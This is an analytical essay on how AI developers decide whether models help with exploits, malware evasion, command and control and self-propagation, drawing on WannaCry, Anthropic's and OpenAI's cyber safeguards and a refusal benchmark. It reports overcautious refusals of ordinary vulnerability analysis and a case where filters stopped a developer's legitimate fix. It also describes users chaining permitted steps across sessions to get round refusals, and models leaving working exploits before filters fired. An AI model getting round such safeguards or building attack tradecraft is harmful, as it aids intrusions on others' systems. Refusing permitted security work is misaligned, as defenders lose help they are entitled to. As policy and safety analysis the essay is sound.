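# Exploit code, malware tradecraft and where AI assistance should stop

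## Exploits, malware and what lies between them

An exploit is code or input that uses a flaw in a computer system to do something the system's owner did not allow. Malware is software built to act on a system against its owner's interests. Attackers often use exploits to install malware, but many people write exploits to get flaws repaired, and much malware arrives without an exploit, for example when someone opens a malicious attachment.

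AI models can write both exploits and malware, so their developers have to decide which requests the models should refuse. One possible rule allows help with the exploit but not with additions that make an attack usable in the field, such as code that hides from security software or spreads to other machines. Whether this rule is sound depends on how the parts of an attack fit together and how easily they can be separated.

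### From a flaw to a lasting intrusion

A technical intrusion starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone break a security rule. *Cyber Weapons and Export Control* (Herr and Rosenzweig, 2015) gives the example of a program that expects to fetch a picture but never checks the file type. An outsider can supply another program in place of the picture, and the computer will run it.

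Many flaws at first give an attacker only a limited ability, such as writing a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Specialists call this an exploit primitive, and turning it into control of the machine takes further work. Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owners' consent to show their weaknesses, has a module that illustrates the steps. According to Rapid7, the company that sponsors the toolkit, the module uses flaws in Windows file sharing to gain the ability to write to memory. It then uses that ability to get administrator privileges, and only then runs code of the tester's choosing.

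By then the tester has a working exploit. A proof of concept (PoC) is a minimal exploit that shows the vulnerability is real and does no further harm; it may only open the calculator on a test machine. The payload is the code that runs once an exploit or a deceived user has let it in, and it can be harmless or it can wipe the disk. Herr and Rosenzweig point out that a programmer writes an exploit to fit a target and a payload to produce an effect. The same exploit can therefore be used with many different payloads, which helps explain why buyers pay up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a single exploit.

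Running code once is rarely enough for theft or extortion. The machine may restart, the operator may want to send new instructions, or the valuable files may be on another computer. Security software may also detect the code. Antivirus (AV) blocks known malicious files, while endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors a machine's behaviour for signs of attack. The five functions that deal with these problems make up operational tradecraft.

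| Function | Purpose | An attacker's use | A legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence evasion | Avoiding, disabling or misleading security software and logs | Staying in a company's network for weeks without an alarm | Testing whether a client's monitoring notices an intruder |
| Obfuscation | Changing the form of code so that people or scanners cannot easily recognise what it does | Keeping known malware from matching an antivirus record | Scrambling a commercial product to deter copying |
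| Persistence | Keeping access after a restart, logout or password change | Returning to a machine after its owner reboots it | Starting a backup program whenever the computer starts |
| Command and control (C2) | A channel and servers through which an operator directs compromised machines | Sending orders to a network of infected computers | Managing an employer's laptops from one console, on a similar design |
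| Self-propagation | Spreading from machine to machine without a person directing each step | Infecting strangers' computers faster than anyone can respond | Studying a worm on a closed laboratory network |

The last column is stronger in some rows than in others. Many ordinary programs start at boot. For propagation in a broad sense, Herr and Rosenzweig can point to Windows Update and the update channels built into other software, but those deliver code to machines whose owners agreed to receive it. A program that finds and enters other people's computers on its own has no everyday counterpart.

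The main customers for the other functions in the table are red teams, people authorised to imitate an attacker to test an organisation's defences. Commercial products such as Cobalt Strike include several of these functions ready-made. This code is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack, and often the only difference between the two uses is whether the machine's owner agreed to it.

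### Two ways to take an attack apart

The standard vocabulary for this comes from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Its ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour drawn from real incidents. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a common taxonomy for offence and defence. A tactic is an attacker's goal, or "reason for performing an action", and a technique is a way of reaching it. For example, persistence is a tactic, and each known method of surviving a restart is a technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19, released on 28 April, has 15 tactics and 222 techniques for company networks.

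That release also split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The older definition, which the American cyber security agency CISA reproduces, covered both uninstalling security software and obfuscating scripts. Stealth means blending in with normal activity while, as MITRE puts it, "leaving defensive systems intact", and Defense Impairment means breaking the security mechanisms themselves. Anyone who writes a rule against helping with "evasion" has to say whether it covers both, because a program that resembles ordinary traffic and one that switches off the antivirus do quite different things to the victim. Beyond that, ATT&CK offers rule-makers little guidance, because an attacker could consult the same entry that a defender uses to build an alarm.

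Herr's PrEP model classifies tools, whereas ATT&CK classifies behaviour. He set it out in 2014 in *PrEP*, a project of CSPRI, a research institute at George Washington University. The name stands for propagation method, exploit and payload. The propagation method carries the code to its target, the exploit compromises part of the system there, and the payload does what the attacker intended. Herr and Rosenzweig use Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, as an example. It travelled over local networks and on USB sticks, used a flaw in the Windows printing service to move between computers, and carried a payload that changed the speed of the centrifuges.

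The two use this division to decide where restrictions belong. They call exploits the "ultimate dual use good" and argue that nobody can tell a malicious exploit from a legitimate one until it is joined to a propagation method or a payload. They would still restrict exploits by putting them on the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which exporters need a licence to ship. They would put payloads that destroy data or equipment on the State Department's munitions list because, they say, such code has no legitimate commercial use, and even penetration testers stop short of damaging a client's systems. They would put spyware on neither list, because they think a definition of weapons that included espionage would be too broad to use. They designed this scheme for American export controls, and it may not suit an AI developer.

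PrEP also has no separate category for tradecraft. Herr and Rosenzweig count a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) as payload, along with the part of Stuxnet that fed false readings to the plant's staff. They count a small program that lands first and downloads the rest as propagation. A rule against tradecraft would therefore have to cover parts of two of PrEP's three categories. A rival scheme in the Journal of Information Warfare handles tradecraft better because it includes, besides the weapon's modules, an attack infrastructure that coordinates and updates them before and after they reach the target.

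### WannaCry, part by part

On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, ransomware that spread as a worm, began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment in Bitcoin to restore them. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint over the attack cites reports that it affected hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, infecting some and leading others to disconnect as a precaution. Hospitals and clinics cancelled 6,912 appointments within a week.

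The attack had four parts. The first was an exploit, EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Server Message Block (SMB), the protocol Windows computers use to share files. Grooten (2018) attributes it to the American National Security Agency; a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had issued a patch. Microsoft's *Exploring the crypt* (2017) traces both the exploit and the second part, a backdoor called DoublePulsar, to this leak. Microsoft (2017) found that the attackers seemed to have copied the backdoor and adjusted it to install their ransomware. The third part was a spreading routine that looked for more vulnerable machines on the victim's own network and at random internet addresses. The fourth encrypted the files.

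The same attackers had already used WannaCry twice without EternalBlue, so there is evidence about which of these made the incident global. The Department of Justice and Symantec, a security company that investigated the earlier attacks, describe three versions of WannaCry.

| Version | How it spread | Concealment of the encrypting code | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (February 2017) | Stolen passwords, inside a network the attackers had already entered | Practically none | One organisation, with over 100 computers infected in two minutes |
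| 1 (March and April) | Backdoors and stolen passwords | Kept in an encrypted module that is harder for antivirus to examine | At least five organisations |
| 2 (May) | EternalBlue, automatically, on local networks and the internet | As in version 1 | Hundreds of thousands of computers |

The encryption hardly changed between versions, so it cannot account for the jump. Nor can defence evasion. The attackers added it in version 1, whose victims remained few. (Version 0 is also awkward for PrEP, since Herr and Rosenzweig require an exploit before they will call something malware, and here stolen passwords did the exploit's job.)

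Version 2 added the exploit and a routine that used it automatically. Symantec attributed the change to the exploit, EternalBlue, which removed the need to steal passwords and to copy the program from computer to computer. By contrast, SecureWorks' *WCry Ransomware Analysis* links the rapid spread to "a separate worm component". WannaCry's history alone is not enough to determine which addition mattered more, because both arrived in the same release.

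That same May, Metasploit gained a module for EternalBlue, which two researchers at the security company RiskSense had reconstructed from the leaked original. Rapid7 (2017) stressed that the module contains no ransomware and does not spread by itself. Testers use it to check whether an intruder could get into a machine, though it is dangerous in the wrong hands. WannaCry had affected only a handful of organisations before it was combined with the exploit. The combination produced a worm that needed neither a password nor a careless click, and the outbreak also depended on the many computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch.

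I would not generalize from one case. A worm doesn't need an exploit in the strict sense. The Love Letter virus of 2000 relied on Windows hiding file extensions, which made a program look like a text file. EternalBlue also continued to do damage outside WannaCry. Grooten reported a year later that other malware was still using both EternalBlue and DoublePulsar, and that detections of EternalBlue were rising.

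The parts are easy to separate as code, but the people who produce them are harder to keep apart. RiskSense published its reconstruction on 9 May 2017, three days before the outbreak, so that testers could check unpatched systems. The Department of Justice cites an analysis by BAE Systems, another security company, which found that the attackers had probably copied some of that code into version 2. Rapid7 maintained that, to its knowledge, no code from the Metasploit module went into WannaCry. It added that the attackers had done the harder part themselves by writing the code that worked with DoublePulsar. RiskSense conceded that criminals might have reused a recording of the exploit's network traffic that its researchers had posted in April, and took the recording down.

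Even if BAE Systems is right, the leaked original had been public for more than three weeks by then, so RiskSense may have saved the attackers some time without giving them anything they could not have obtained elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to AI, where "uplift" means what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools already available.

### Where a line could go

A spokesperson for Rapid7 told eWeek that the critical difference between the Metasploit module and WannaCry was purpose. That is fair, but purpose isn't always clear from code, and an AI model usually receives only the request. A developer can add a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. The developer can also offer verified access, which gives wider permissions to users whose identity and work it has checked. Either way, it must first decide what to stop,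 and there are four candidates.

AI assistance could stop where malware tradecraft begins. A model would then help RiskSense reconstruct EternalBlue for testing, but would refuse to write the routine that spread WannaCry from one computer to the next or the module that hid its encryption from antivirus software.

AI assistance could stop earlier, at the exploit. RiskSense would then get no help with the reconstruction either, whatever it planned to do with the result.

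The limit on AI assistance could depend on who the user is. An assistant would help RiskSense, once verified, with the exploit and perhaps with tradecraft too, but would not help an anonymous user who made the same request.

Or the developer could judge each request separately, by what the code would do, which systems it would affect, and how much work would remain before anyone could use it in an attack.

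## The case for stopping at evasion, command and control, and propagation

The first of these rules would let a model help with exploits but not with tradecraft. The argument for it is that the owner of a vulnerable system can learn a good deal from an exploit, but has little use for code that hides on the system, takes commands from an outsider or spreads to other people's computers. Refusing to help with such code would therefore hinder attackers a lot without depriving defenders of much.

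### What defenders do with an exploit

Large organisations receive more vulnerability reports than they can act on at once. Some reports are wrong, and others describe flaws that no outsider could reach. If a PoC opens the calculator on a test machine, the flaw is real, and staff have a reason to fix it before flaws that only crash a program. After patching, they can run the PoC again, and if the calculator still opens, the patch has failed. RiskSense published its reconstruction of EternalBlue with this kind of checking in mind.

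A minimal exploit is enough for authorized testing. The code does not need to evade detection because the owner has agreed to the test, and it does not need to spread because a result from one machine is usually sufficient.

Security researchers have long shared their findings for similar reasons. Under responsible or coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, allows time for a patch and then publishes, so that every owner learns what to install. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, wrote in a July 2026 post on its cyber safeguards that security professionals have long considered this practice beneficial on balance, because a published report helps the people repairing a flaw more than those hoping to exploit it. The company also quotes the US government, which has called responsible disclosure "clearly in the national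 interest" in the vast majority of cases.

The tradition of public disclosure does not fully justify a rule that allows help with exploits. Someone who finds a flaw can describe it, and the vendor can fix it, without anyone publishing a working exploit. Disclosure also informs everyone at about the same time, including the people who have to install the patch, whereas a model that writes an exploit gives it to one user, who may never tell the vendor. The case for helping with exploits therefore has to rest mainly on their value in testing, and on the assumption that many of the people who ask for them are using them for that.

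Anthropic accepts the tradition but rejects that extension. It blocks its Claude Fable 5 model from automatically generating exploits because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a patch.

### Why tradecraft looks different

Covert control of a machine is mostly useful to someone the owner would remove if they discovered them. Someone who has the owner's agreement can ask for an account. An administrator who manages a company's laptops from one console has no reason to disguise the traffic, and disguising it would only alarm colleagues. Spreading a program without consent is also mostly useful to intruders, because a company that wants a program on all its computers can install it openly.

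Tradecraft is also reusable. An exploit loses much of its value as owners install the patch, whereas a C2 system does not depend on any particular flaw. An attacker can combine it with the next exploit, or with a stolen password and no exploit, as WannaCry's developers did in their first version. A model that helps with C2 may therefore contribute to many intrusions. This argument is weaker for defence evasion, because a method of hiding can also stop working as antivirus makers add detections.

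Self-propagating code is also dangerous when nobody intends harm. A tester who runs an exploit against the wrong computer harms that computer, whereas a worm that escapes from a test can harm strangers nobody chose as targets, and its author may be unable to stop it. A closed laboratory network reduces this risk, but a model that sees only a request cannot check whether the network is closed.

These considerations make the case for a model helping with tradecraft weaker than the case for it helping with exploits. They do not show that help with exploits is safe, and a developer could accept all of them and still refuse both.

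### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic has done roughly this with Fable 5. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company made the model available worldwide again at the start of July 2026. Anthropic also published a four-category list of what the model's classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples from Anthropic's list | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
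|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | AV and EDR bypass, obfuscation, log tampering; C2 and covert channels; malware development; self-spreading mechanisms; ransomware and other destructive attacks; exfiltration of stolen data | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development; penetration testing and red teaming; privilege escalation, lateral movement and persistence; finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better controls to limit access to "known good actors" |
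| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Repairing known vulnerabilities; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from classifier errors |

(Privilege escalation means gaining wider rights on a machine. Lateral movement means going from one machine to others on the same network.)

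Anthropic regards all security capabilities as dual use to some degree. It gives three grounds for prohibiting some of them: they have relatively little direct defensive benefit, they are overtly criminal, or they contribute to a very high degree of harm. In its account, the prohibited capabilities all offer attackers "far more" and defenders "much less". It describes the high-risk techniques as part of security professionals' daily work, where legitimate use differs from harmful use only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation.

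The arrangement resembles Herr and Rosenzweig's export scheme, except that Anthropic prohibits spyware along with other malware, while they would leave spyware off both of their lists.

Anthropic's boundary also divides operational tradecraft. It prohibits defence evasion, obfuscation, C2 and self-propagation, but allows persistence, as it does exploit development. Anthropic gives no separate reason for this, though the asymmetry argument can provide one, since much ordinary software also has to survive a restart.

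The placement of persistence is hard to apply consistently, because the prohibited category includes backdoors and rootkits (malware that hides deep in the operating system), and attackers install both largely to keep their access. A tester's question about how an intruder might return after a reboot counts as persistence, while a request for a backdoor counts as malware, although the code might do the same job in both cases.

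Lateral movement and self-propagation are similarly hard to tell apart, because the main difference is whether a person directs each step. The first version of WannaCry, which spread through one organisation using stolen passwords, could be either. It would be lateral movement if an operator chose each machine. Its speed makes it look more like a worm, but it stayed within a single network.

The categories also don't depend on how serious the target is. Anthropic puts security assessments of industrial safety systems under high-risk dual use, one category less restricted than obfuscation. A mistake in such an assessment could do far more damage than an obfuscated script, so this placement makes sense only if Anthropic is comparing how much attackers and defenders each gain. Anthropic does prohibit sabotaging physical processes.

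### When the difference matters

Ordinary users of Fable 5 should be blocked from both "prohibited" and "high-risk" techniques, so the distinction makes no difference to them. In practice the blocks extend further, because Anthropic deliberately stops some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for previous models.

By October 2026, Anthropic was describing its generally available models as having safeguards that "block most cyber work" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). That month, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) warned ordinary users that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, although the July list had called malware reverse engineering benign.

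KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) describes a software engineer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple vulnerabilities in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished it with GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. This is one person's account, and he did not name the Claude model involved, but the safeguards stopped work that was still well short of exploit code, let alone malware tradecraft.

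The distinction between dual-use and prohibited work makes a practical difference only where a developer can give some users more access than others. In July 2026 Anthropic was already doing this for its Opus and Sonnet models through the Cyber Verification Program, a form of verified access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains that approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or developing offensive security tools, but left the blocks on prohibited use in place. Whether Claude helped an approved professional tester could therefore depend on which category the task fell into.

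That makes Anthropic's practice weaker support for the first rule than it appears from the labels. The company agrees that a line should be drawn before evasion, command and control, and propagation, but not that everyone should get help with whatever falls short of it.

### Usage policies at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic draws a different line in its usage policy, which applies to everyone who uses its products. It enforces the policy by warning, limiting or suspending users, in addition to any blocks on individual requests.

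Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure, effective from 15 September 2025. The company said it would continue to support work that strengthens security, such as finding vulnerabilities with the owner's consent. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pone límites a la IA Claude* (2025), the section ranged from discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities to distributing malicious code and developing tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. The section thus grouped exploits with malware, and Anthropic emphasised consent as a condition.

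The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, as Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026) reported in advance. Most of the policy's items on computer attacks apply only to people who act without authorisation. These people may not exploit vulnerabilities, build automated tools to compromise many systems at scale, or bypass endpoint protection or monitoring tools. A tester with the owner's permission may therefore bypass such tools, but Fable 5's classifiers should block AV and EDR bypass for everyone. Anthropic allows for this mismatch by stating that a block does not in itself indicate a violation.

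Two of the policy's items do not mention authorisation. One covers creating or distributing malware, and the other covers denial-of-service attacks and tools for managing botnets, which are networks of infected computers. These items come closest to the asymmetry argument, because they treat some tools as objectionable whoever uses them. But the section's heading refers to compromising systems "without authorization", and a closing exemption covers research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or has permission to test. An authorised tester who wants to write malware for an exercise could reasonably read the policy either way.

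Google has not clearly adopted a line between exploits and malware. Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives "facilitating phishing or malware" as an example of compromising security and does not mention exploits. But the example illustrates a broader rule, which 9to5Google reproduces, against compromising the security of Google's or anyone else's services, and an attack with an exploit would break that rule too. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and a researcher could invoke those exceptions for malware as well as for an exploit.

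### Prohibited techniques that defenders use

The asymmetry argument depends on defenders having little use for the techniques on the prohibited list. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, including defence evasion and data exfiltration. Red teams, for instance, need evasion to test a client's monitoring. Anthropic prohibits these techniques anyway because their potential for harm is so high and they appear frequently in real attacks.

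Those two reasons, harm and frequency of use, cannot separate evasion from exploits. In the same post, Anthropic describes the high-risk dual-use category as having "a high potential for harm", and attackers also frequently escalate privileges and move through networks. If harm and frequency were enough, lateral movement would belong on the prohibited list. The only possible reason in Anthropic's account for leaving it off is its value to defenders, but the company has just acknowledged that evasion has such value too.

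Attackers might still gain far more from evasion even if defenders use it regularly, so the concession does not refute the argument outright. But the asymmetry is then a matter of degree, and someone would have to estimate how much each side gains from evasion and compare that with the same estimate for exploits. Anthropic published no such figures with its categories.

Without figures, the argument has to be judged one technique at a time. Of the three, it is most convincing for self-propagation, because the main legitimate use is research on a closed network, few people do that research, and a mistake can reach strangers' computers. Ransomware is an even clearer case. Command and control is a harder case because an openly run management system can have much the same design and the objection applies mainly to concealment.

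Defence evasion fits the argument worst, partly because Anthropic groups such different techniques under that name. Tampering with logs destroys evidence that the owner needs. Obfuscation can leave a victim's defences untouched, and software companies use it to protect their products. Anthropic lists obfuscation under defence evasion, so it may not mean to include copy protection, but a classifier would have to tell the two uses apart. Anthropic could have treated log tampering and obfuscation differently by using MITRE's split between Stealth and Defense Impairment.

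A method for evading an antivirus program also exposes a weakness in that program, and its maker can use a demonstration to fix the weakness, much as any other vendor uses a PoC. The reasoning behind disclosure therefore applies to some evasion research too. It does not extend to building the method into ready-to-use malware, from which the maker would learn little more. But the same distinction between a demonstration and a finished tool would apply to exploits.

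Anthropic's stricter standard for Opus and Sonnet avoids some of these problems. It defined prohibited use as activity that is almost always malicious and has little or no legitimate defensive application, with mass data exfiltration and ransomware code as examples. Defence evasion does not meet that definition if defenders use it regularly.

The company has since moved closer to the stricter standard for the professionals it verifies. A later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several things no verified user may do, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion. The list omits evasion, C2 and malware development, but Anthropic presents it as incomplete, so the omission does not amount to permission. However, Anthropic now lets approved red teams imitate attackers and develop offensive tools, and it would be difficult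 to do either realistically without evasion or C2.

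## The case for stopping earlier, at the exploit

A developer could also have its model refuse to write exploits for unverified users. The argument for this is that a working exploit is already the dangerous part. An attacker who has one can get the remaining parts elsewhere, so a model that writes the exploit but refuses to hide it or make it spread withholds the easier part.

WannaCry fits this account fairly well, since its developers had working ransomware for months but infected few organisations until they added EternalBlue. An attacker today can find C2 and persistence ready-made in Cobalt Strike, or in Metasploit, which is free to download. But WannaCry's developers could not get everything ready-made, because they had to put together a spreading routine.

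Metasploit also contains exploits, including one for EternalBlue. If help with tradecraft matters little because tradecraft is available elsewhere, then help with a well-known exploit matters little too. The argument therefore has to be about exploits that nobody has published, and most vulnerabilities have no public exploit. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises results from Householder and colleagues, who found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued vulnerabilities, about 4%. Many of the others may be of no use to an attacker, but a model that writes exploits on request could supply the missing code for the useful ones.

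### From a patch to an attack

A patch protects the people who install it, but a skilled reader can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. Owners have a chance to update while this work is under way, and a model that does it quickly leaves them less time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, got full marks on a benchmark that supplies a patch and a short description for each flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, however, that some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data.

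With open-source software, attackers can often see the patch before anyone announces the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which presents a method for generating PoCs from patches, examined 26,803 vulnerabilities with patches on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, programmers had committed the fix before the vulnerability became public. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147. In that time, an attacker who watches the project can study the fix, while most owners have no reason to hurry to install it. The sample excludes closed-source software, and the gap doesn't show that attackers used this opportunity.

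Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 vulnerabilities that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited in actual attacks, and reported an average time to exploit of five days. They call their figures conservative because reports of attacks usually omit the date of the first one or give only its month or quarter.

Attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws as zero-days, meaning they had an exploit before there was a patch. A model that refused to turn patches into exploits would have made no difference to those first attacks, though it might have kept the exploits from other attackers later. Whether a model will find and exploit unreported flaws matters more for zero-days.

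Researchers publish exploit code quickly too. In Householder and colleagues' sample, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because some exploits appeared much later. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found a median of 12 days after disclosure for serious flaws that had a public PoC and were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

None of these studies shows that the interval has shortened. They cover different sets of flaws, and some measure the time to published code, others the time to a known attack. Charrier and Weiner's average is also for a year before the current models existed. The claim that attackers can now turn a patch into an attack quickly rests mainly on what models do in tests.

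### Whether published exploits lead to attacks

If a lack of exploits is what limits attackers, attacks should increase when exploit code becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras found something close to this in data from 11 million computers. They identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That is the largest increase among only 18 flaws, and it followed disclosure of the flaw, which may or may not have come with a PoC.

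A larger and more recent comparison supports the idea less. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares vulnerabilities in the products of four groups of firms and describes public exploit code and real attacks as "only loosely linked". Between 2.25% and 4.75% of each group's vulnerabilities had public exploit code by late October 2026, and between 0.61% and 1.83% had known attacks within 90 days of publication. The group with the most public exploit code had a slightly lower attack rate than a group with about half as much. In one group, the median exploited flaw had public evidence of an attack on the day the flaw was published, so a later PoC could not have contributed to that attack.

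Even a close link between published PoCs and attacks would be hard to interpret. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found that PoCs are most common for types of vulnerability that are easy to exploit and have a high impact. Attackers have good reason to choose those flaws whether or not anyone has published a PoC. A loose link doesn't show that exploit code is harmless, since many attackers use code that never becomes public.

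An exploit written by a model is more like that private code, because it goes to a single user. If that user is an attacker, fewer people can misuse the exploit than if it were public, but the owners of vulnerable systems get no warning. Studies of exploit publication are therefore only a rough guide to the effects of a model's help.

### The public version of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI drew the line at exploits when it released Astra to the general public. According to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, defenders can use the model for secure code review and patching, but it refuses "more advanced cybersecurity tasks such as creating proof-of-concept exploits". A programmer can therefore ask Astra to find and repair a flaw, but not to demonstrate that the flaw was exploitable.

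In OpenAI's own test, reported in the system card, Astra with its default safeguards completed only 2.4% of requests for PoC exploits and 7.4% of red-teaming requests. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5% of the PoC requests, so OpenAI was already refusing nearly all of them before Astra.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out whole attacks on such targets. A model can therefore count as Critical for its exploits alone, even if it cannot evade detection or spread. This is close to the view that the exploit is already the dangerous product.

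But the refusal goes much further than that threshold. It covers PoCs in general, including one that only crashes a program through an already patched flaw. One reason for such a wide margin is that, as OpenAI warns in its threat model, a user can combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools into a harmful whole. If someone gets an exploit from Astra and the tradecraft from another source, a refusal that covers only tradecraft is never triggered.

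OpenAI did not present the limit as permanent. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. In the launch post, OpenAI promised less restrictive safeguards within weeks through Daybreak, its verified-access programme. The rule is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thought prudent at launch than of where it thinks the line belongs.

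### What CyberDualEval tested

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models handle requests on either side of this line. Its 430 tasks were built from known vulnerabilities and hacking competitions, and each was divided into three phases.

In the analysis phase, the model has to find and explain a flaw in source code without being told what is wrong. In the proof-of-concept (PoC) phase, it also receives a description of the vulnerability and has to produce a minimal demonstration. In the exploit phase, it has to achieve something an attacker would want, such as running code on the target or retrieving private information. For one flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, the three tasks are to explain faulty error handling, make PHP crash, and gain remote control of a server. Each phase starts afresh, so a refusal in one does not affect the next.

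Requests for PoCs are the difficult ones, because some PoCs are almost finished exploits. Saebo and colleagues therefore gave each PoC task a Task Weaponization Score, which estimates how much work would remain before someone could misuse a correct, minimal PoC.

| Score | What the PoC provides | Who could finish the work | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is real and reachable, such as a crash | An expert exploit developer | 99 |
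| 2 | A limited effect that helps with later exploitation | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | A strong exploit primitive that still needs tuning or combining with other steps | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
| 4 | Unauthorised access or damage, immediately or after trivial changes | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | 193 |

Three security experts assigned the scores, usually by majority vote. Pairs of experts chose the same score only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a task belonged in the lower two levels or the upper two. The main results depend on that division. Saebo and colleagues treat analysis requests and the 157 PoCs at levels 1 and 2 as safe, for a total of 587. They treat the other 273 PoCs and all 430 exploit requests as risky.

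They also checked whether the scores predict anything by giving two models a working PoC and asking for a full exploit. Both models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, are open-weight, so anyone can download them. On 27 tasks at level 4, DeepSeek's successes rose from 15 without the PoC to 26 with it, and MiMo's rose from 21 to 26. On 24 tasks at level 3, DeepSeek's rose from 14 to 17 and MiMo's from 11 to 18. Neither model succeeded on any of the nine level 1 tasks that the researchers added for this experiment.

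The level 4 result is good evidence that some PoCs are already what an attacker wants. Level 4 tasks make up 45% of the benchmark, but their share among all vulnerabilities is probably lower, because nearly a third of the benchmark's tasks come from a database of verified exploits. The level 1 results point the other way, since a PoC that only causes a crash leaves the hard work undone. At level 4, the two models often wrote the exploit without any PoC, so withholding one would not have stopped a user who could run those models.

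### What the models refused

The seven closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, were five from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Five of the seven refused every PoC and exploit request, including the 157 lower-risk PoCs.

| Models | PoC requests refused | Risky requests completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | All | None |
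| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% of lower-risk, 75.8% of higher-risk | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% of lower-risk, 12.8% of higher-risk | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro, GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | Very few (at most 10 refusals in all three phases together) | 59.3% to 63.6% |

(The last column covers only tasks where the researchers could check the result automatically.)

The five strictest models accepted between 37.6% and 72.4% of safe requests. A model that accepted every analysis request and refused everything else would score 73.3%. Astra came closest, at 72.4%, because it refused only five analysis requests, and its behavior almost exactly matched what OpenAI had announced.

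Claude Opus 5.5 was at the bottom of the range. Since it refused every PoC, its 37.6% must come entirely from analysis, or about 221 of 430 requests, which means it refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. It succeeded on 78.1% of the checkable safe requests it accepted, so lack of skill was not the reason. Refusals meant to start at the exploit can evidently extend well into ordinary code review.

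Saebo and colleagues conclude that the closed models are too cautious and don't distinguish well between risky and safe requests. That is true of the 157 lower-risk PoCs, but the two models that accepted some PoCs were no better at telling risky from safe. Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk PoCs more often than higher-risk ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted most of both. On the benchmark's main measure, which gives equal weight to accepting safe requests and refusing risky ones, Astra's blanket refusal scored highest of all ten models. Separating lower-risk from higher-risk PoCs might be better in principle, but none of these models managed to do it.

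Provider filters or automatic switches to another model, rather than the models' own decisions, accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. A late refusal may come after the user has what they wanted. Astra's refusals came almost immediately, but Opus 4.8 worked for much longer before the filter stopped it. In eight of the phases it refused, it had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. GPT-5.6 Terra had done so in four.

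On a subset of 50 tasks, the researchers also told five of the models why the user was asking. The reasons included a university assignment, defensive work and a penetration test with written permission. The responses of three models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less likely to accept safe requests and GPT-5.6 Terra became less likely to refuse risky ones, neither of which a legitimate tester would want. The university assignment had the largest effect on both models.

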